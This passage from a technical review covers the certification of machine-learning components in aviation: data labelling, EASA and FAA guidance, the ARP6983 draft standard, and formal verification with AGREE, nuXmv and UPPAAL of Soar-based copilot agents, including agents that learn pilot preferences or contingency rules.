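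Accurate labels are necessary for safety, because a network trained on misplaced lines is likely to learn to misplace them. But an average over pixels can hide a dangerous error. If all 120 reference frames had the same number of line pixels, ALINA could miss the line completely in nearly two of them, find every pixel in the rest, and still score about 98.45%. The missed frames might show a junction where the aircraft has to turn.

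Even perfect labels would describe only the scenes that the cameras recorded. The morning-trained network in Cofer's taxiing demonstration showed the danger of training on a limited set of scenes. The labelling results therefore support a claim about data preparation. To show safety, engineers would also have to measure how far the aircraft strays from the centreline when it uses a network trained on the labels, including in rain, at night and at other airports.

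### Guidance in late 2026

EASA and the FAA have issued initial guidance on certifying AI, according to Christensen and colleagues. EASA's concept paper describes a W-shaped development process, which extends the usual sequence of design and testing with stages for training and checking a model. EASA and Daedalean (2021) worked on this process in an earlier joint project. Under EASA's objectives, a developer must quantify how well the model will perform on new inputs and show that it behaves stably across all its operating conditions. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

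In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, found that it was still unclear how to certify learning systems with confidence.

The industry standard, which the standards bodies SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, described the seventh draft, which covers only frozen components trained on labelled examples, and only up to level C. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

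The data requirements partly answer the objection about traceability. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, developers use the requirements to define the conditions in which the component will operate, then choose training and test images that represent those conditions. An auditor could trace a requirement about sunrise glare to a set of glare images and to the network's results on them. However, nobody can trace the images to particular weights. An auditor also cannot work backwards from the weights to find behaviour that no requirement calls for, which is half the purpose of traceability in DO-178C.

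Engineers could also measure coverage of operating conditions instead of coverage of code. This would be more informative, since it would show that AssistTaxi has no night images. But it depends on engineers having listed the right conditions, and each combination of conditions includes countless different images. One of the open questions listed by AVSI, an aerospace research consortium, is how to determine that a training set is correct and complete.

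The draft also calls for evidence about unintended behaviour. In Cofer's outline, developers must examine how the trained model responds to new inputs, to small disturbances and to inputs near the edge of its intended conditions. He thought simple networks with a few numerical inputs could meet these demands even at level A, through formal proof or extremely dense testing, but did not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to do so yet. The committee is more cautious and excludes everything above level C, partly because the technology is new.

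Under such rules, the developer of a taxiway network trained only on AssistTaxi could reasonably claim no more than that the data represent clear days at two Florida airports. The developer would need new images and new tests before asking a regulator to approve the network for anywhere else.

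## Formal proof as evidence for agents that learn

An agent built from written rules avoids some of the problems with neural networks, because a reviewer can read the rules and a program can search through everything they allow. Bhattacharyya's most direct evidence about assuring intelligent systems comes from such agents. In a 2021 air-taxi study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a rule-based copilot and checked it by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. That copilot did not learn, but some of the group's other agents do, and it is harder to say what a proof covers for them.

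### From crew training to a copilot

The requirements came from Crew Resource Management, the training that teaches airline pilots to work as a crew. The copilot has to wait for the pilot to acknowledge what it reports, and the pilot has the final say.

The team applied these principles to two emergencies in a simulated AW609, a tilt-rotor aircraft. In the first, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot detects that the GPS position differs from the positions given by lidar (laser ranging) and by an inertial unit that tracks the aircraft's motion. It works out the position from those two and tells the pilot, who can agree or disagree that GPS is unreliable. In the second, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, and the copilot proposes another site and a route and gives its reasons.

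Bhattacharyya and colleagues then modelled the pilot, the copilot and the sensors as connected components. They gave the pilot and copilot each an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed. The tool AGREE checks whether the contracts together imply the properties wanted of the whole team. Under the pilot's contract, the pilot answers every message about an unreliable sensor. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot really place requirements on a person, so this contract records how they expect the pilot to behave. A display could enforce parts of such a contract, for example by greying out the abort option except during landing.

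They wrote the copilot in Soar and flew it in X-Plane, a flight simulator, with errors added to the GPS reading. Finally, they built a translator that turns Soar rules into input for nuXmv, a model checker. A model checker searches a model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property, whereas a simulator covers only the flights somebody runs.

### One requirement, checked twice

One requirement is that if the pilot disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the active sensor must not change. The active sensor is the one the aircraft is navigating by. Under its contract, the copilot chooses it at each time step as follows:

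1. If there was no recommended sensor at the previous step, keep the active sensor.
2. Otherwise, if the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable, switch to the recommended one.
3. Otherwise, keep the active sensor.

The copilot needs the pilot's agreement to switch sensors, so if the pilot disagrees, it keeps the current sensor whether or not it had recommended another. AGREE proves this for every sequence of inputs the model allows, but the result holds only if the real copilot software satisfies its contract.

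The nuXmv check was meant to supply that missing part. nuXmv proved that the translated agent never changes sensor before a sensor is faulty and the pilot has agreed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues admit that this is not exactly the requirement in the contract. They had designed the Soar agent in parallel with the contracts, and the agent did not represent a recommended sensor. AGREE and nuXmv also use different logics, and referring to a variable's previous value is awkward in nuXmv. For each AGREE requirement, the team therefore checked the closest property that nuXmv could express. An engineer has to judge whether each property is close enough to its requirement, since neither tool proves it.

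The contracts check that a new sensor is reliable before the switch, but the Soar agent skipped this check, so a pilot who agreed to a switch could have moved from one bad sensor to another. The requirement about disagreement would still have held. The team found the difference while matching the contracts to the agent, and proposed a systematic mapping between the two to fix it.

### Nine errors in a small copilot

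The team ran 24 queries for the faulty-sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. One kind of query checks whether the agent always eventually marks GPS as unreliable after the GPS error exceeds its limit. Another checks that the throttle never exceeds its maximum of 1.0. The longest query took 140 steps of execution.

Together, the proofs and simulations exposed nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. One throttle rule covered values below and above 0.9 but omitted exactly 0.9, so the throttle went past 1.0. The agent also missed the pilot's agree-or-disagree response, ignored the pilot's choice after an aborted landing, and never cleared the abort signal after handling it. The fifth design error was the skipped reliability check. Two more errors were in the requirements. The formula for recommending a sensor had misplaced parentheses, and a pilot's contract put the choice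 of landing site one step too late.

A tester who tried boundary values would probably have caught the throttle error too. Exhaustive search has a clearer advantage with errors that appear only after a long time. By 2018, Bhattacharyya's group had built a translator from Soar to another model checker, UPPAAL, for a copilot that handled engine failure during take-off. UPPAAL found a counter in that copilot that could grow without limit. The counter had never overflowed in simulation because some event in the flight always happened first.

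The last two of the nine errors were in the translation, and these matter most for certification because they affect the evidence itself. The translator converted an internal Soar variable that it should have left out. It also treated some decimal numbers as whole numbers, because Soar does not declare which is which. The team reports that one such wrong declaration, for the air brake, "caused all properties that should not prove to prove". They noticed the error because the proofs came back immediately, and they corrected it. They publish the translator's algorithm but no proof that the translated model always behaves like the original agent. The translator also distinguishes only between rules with and without priority, while Soar has several grades of preference.

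A proof also depends on how engineers describe the aircraft. The team gave nuXmv a template of the AW609's behaviour taken from X-Plane, including how altitude responds to throttle. Without it, nuXmv reported failures such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle and sensors that recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. The first is unrealistic for a working aircraft. Engineers might want to keep the second in the analysis, because GPS reception among tall buildings could well fail and recover within seconds.

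### Learning a pilot's preferences

Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning to future work. Ganeriwala and colleagues addressed it in the 2025 study of the agent that learns when a pilot wants sensor warnings. That study builds partly on work that Nandith Narayan and others presented in 2023. The agent's behaviour is fixed when sensor error is in the normal or safety-critical range. At levels 1 and 2, which lie between those ranges, it learns the pilot's preference separately for GPS, lidar and the inertial unit.

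The agent learns by reinforcement, adjusting a score for each choice according to the rewards it receives. In each training trial, the researchers introduced a random error and the agent decided whether to warn. A scripted pilot (a program standing in for a person) gave the agent +1 if the decision matched the pilot's preference and −1 if not. In the tests that followed, the error grew step by step until it reached the safety threshold.

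The script probably made learning easier than a real cockpit would. It rewarded the agent for correctly staying silent, but a real pilot responds only to warnings that appear. An agent that wrongly stayed silent might get no feedback, and so would not learn from the mistake.

The researchers tried several ways of choosing between warning and silence. One was Boltzmann selection, in which the agent chooses at random but favours the option with the higher score. If *w* is the score for warning and *s* the score for silence, the usual formula is

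probability of warning = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w* − *s*)/*T*</sup>)

where *T*, called the temperature, sets how much the agent experiments. If *w* is 1 and *s* is −1, the agent warns about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 99.97% of the time at 0.25. An agent that selects this way is nondeterministic in the strict sense, though only within the two learned levels.

Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but their figures are inconsistent. The pilot was scripted to prefer a warning whenever the error was 9 or more, which means at level 2 but not level 1, apparently for every sensor. Four of the six entries in their table of pilot preferences conflict with that script. The table shows a warning for GPS at level 1 but not level 2, for lidar at both levels, and for the inertial unit at neither.

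The learned scores do not show whether the table or the script is right. For warnings at low error, the agent's score was 0.95 for the inertial unit, although both the table and the script call for silence there. For lidar it was −1.00, which fits the script but not the table. Swapping the two sensors' labels would make both scores fit the table, so a labelling mistake is possible. As published, the results show that the agent's scores changed with feedback, but they are weak evidence that it learned the right preferences.

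### When the pilot does not answer

The study's proofs concern the fixed behaviour and the exchange of messages. Under the copilot's contract in the architecture model, a sensor in the normal range counts as reliable and one in the safety-critical range does not. The model leaves out the learning algorithm. Ganeriwala and colleagues write that a pilot's agreement should make a similar warning more "likely" in future and that disagreement should make it less likely, but they define likelihood only in the Soar agent.

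They also used AMASE, an extension of AGREE for analysing faults, to see what happens when a pilot ignores a warning. One requirement failed trivially, because it simply states that the pilot responds. Another says that an unreliable sensor may stay active only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step. AMASE found a counterexample with two steps:

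- At the first step, sensor 1 is active and unreliable, with an error at level 1. A reliable sensor is available, but the pilot does not answer.
- At the second step, sensor 1 is still active, its error has risen to level 2, and the pilot still has not answered.

None of the three excuses applies at the second step, so the requirement fails regardless of what the agent has learned.

The Soar agent has a partial remedy that does not appear in this counterexample. If the pilot says nothing for five seconds, the agent can switch to a reliable sensor by itself. The researchers allow this when the error is "within a safety threshold", which could mean a severe error or one that is not yet severe. If they mean a severe error, the switch would not help in the counterexample, where the error is at levels 1 and 2. The remedy also breaks the 2021 contract, under which the active sensor stays the same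 unless the pilot agrees to change it. Engineers who give an agent more freedom may have to rewrite its requirements before they can prove that it meets them.

### How much the fixed limits cover

Rushby's idea was a proof that holds whatever the software learns, and the fixed ranges apply it to warnings. Such a proof does not show that the agent warns early enough. A pilot who is busy, or tired of alarms, might reject warnings at both intermediate levels. The agent would learn to stay silent there, and the next pilot might hear nothing about a slowly growing error until it became critical. The agent would still be within every fixed limit. Whether this is acceptable depends on where engineers set the critical threshold and how long a pilot needs to respond, and engineers have to determine both by studying aircraft and people.

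Even the word "reliable" has a narrow meaning in these models. In the 2021 model, a sensor is reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. Closeness is mutual, so there can be zero, two or three reliable sensors but never just one, as AGREE proved. In a real aircraft, lidar and the inertial unit could drift in the same direction while GPS stayed correct. The copilot would then report GPS as faulty, and if the pilot agreed, the aircraft would switch to a wrong position without breaking any of the nine properties the team proved.

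In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lin and Logsdon (2026) review methods for checking autonomous systems at NASA's Goddard centre. They likewise warn that evidence about a model does not automatically extend to the full system.

### Proofs about agents that had learned

The 2025 warning study reports architecture proofs and simulations, but no model-checking results for the Soar agent after it had learned. In the abstract of her talk, Jennifer Davis of Collins Aerospace makes the stronger statement that, after the team added a function that learns when a pilot wants an early warning, "each of the requirements was proved of the resulting system".

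This is credible if the requirements concern fixed limits and messages, because such requirements can hold whatever threshold the agent learns. The abstract does not list the requirements or specify whether the team proved them for every possible threshold or for one the agent had already learned. The counterexample about the silent pilot does not contradict Davis, because it arose only after the researchers deliberately broke the assumption that pilots respond.

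Other records of the project are consistent with her account but do not settle the point. Loonwerks' *AHMIIAS*, the project's code repository, includes Soar agents with reinforcement learning, verification models and the translator to nuXmv. A 2025 article in the journal *Systems Engineering* also covers a learning agent. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) later summarized that article in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*. They write that its framework models the agent's rules and reinforcement learning in Soar, then automatically translates the agent into nuXmv, but they do not say whether the scores could still change during the proof.

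The clearest account of a proof about learned rules concerns a drone that loses its radio link. In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (2021), Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues, including Bhattacharyya, gave a Soar agent a contingency plan. Over a populated area, the drone should wait one minute for the link to return and then fly back to base. Over a lightly populated area, two instructions applied at once, one to wait one minute and the other to wait eight.

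In Soar, such a tie is called an impasse. Soar works on the problem separately and stores the solution as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that the same tie does not stop it again. The agent learned to use timers of two and four minutes and to prefer the shorter one. Neogi and colleagues print the same rule twice, once as the new four-minute timer and once as the preference for shorter timers. Its content fits only the preference, because it selects two minutes when the choice is between two and four.

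They then checked six requirements in UPPAAL. Four concerned the timer and the choice of contingency. The fifth required the drone to turn round in an emergency, such as when the one-minute timer runs out over a populated area, and the sixth required learned rules to resolve ties. The slower part of the sixth check took about 21 seconds on average on a laptop, and at most 24 seconds in 100 runs. None of the six directly states the limit meant to constrain the learning, that the drone must not spend more than a minute over a populated area without a link. The fifth comes closest, but ordering a turn after one minute does not show that the drone has left the area by then.

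The agent had probably stopped learning by the time of the proof. Neogi and colleagues write that the agent "including the learned rules" was "then formally verified", which suggests that the learning came first. They also say they expanded the search to include potential learning behaviour, but they do not explain which future rules this covered.

A companion paper on the drone, *Assuring Intelligent Systems* (Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2021), adds a proof that the translation to UPPAAL is correct. It describes the approach as "agnostic to the learning mechanism". That makes sense for a finished set of rules, since the translation works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote them. But when the agent learns another rule, the old proof no longer covers the whole agent.

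Engineers could repeat the proof each time the agent learns a rule, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed on their poster about pilots' checklists. A slow query takes around 20 seconds, so engineers could check a small agent's new rules between flights. The agent's rules would still be fixed during flight. To let it use a new rule at once, engineers would need a run-time monitor or a proof that covers every rule it might learn.

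### Later work

*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* is about making such checks easier to set up. It uses the Common Model of Cognition, a general outline of the mind's parts that several research frameworks share, to connect those frameworks to nuXmv. Ganeriwala and colleagues used three toy models, each written both in Soar and in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. One model eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, another recalls who was where, and the third measures out two litres of water using a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug.

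In their abstract, Ganeriwala and colleagues mention verifying that the models complete their tasks and stop. For the first model, this is easy to see without a tool. It has four possible states, and eating and drinking each remove one need, so it stops after at most two actions. The jug model is a better test, because the ACT-R version can loop. But the researchers ran no automated verification. They translated the models by hand, found this tedious and error-prone, and want to build a compiler to do it. They also left out chunking in Soar and random variation in ACT-R's memory retrieval. Like Bhattacharyya and colleagues in 2021, they list learning as future work.

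Bhattacharyya's current project, TRANSCEND, covers the people who use such systems as well as the software. According to the university's announcement, Florida Tech and its partners want a common framework for engineers and operators to judge whether learning-based safety systems for aviation are trustworthy. Florida Tech's *Transcend* divides this goal into three parts: the outputs should be accurate, robust and reliable; operators should believe them to an appropriate degree; and the outputs should be useful and arrive in time to act on. Florida Tech's *TRANSCEND Technical Challenge Areas* adds that the team will compare how formal methods, machine learning and human-factors research each define and measure trust. Proofs like those for the copilot could support the first part of the goal. The team will need experiments with real pilots to find out whether they believe a warning when they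 should, because a scripted pilot responds however its programmers decide.
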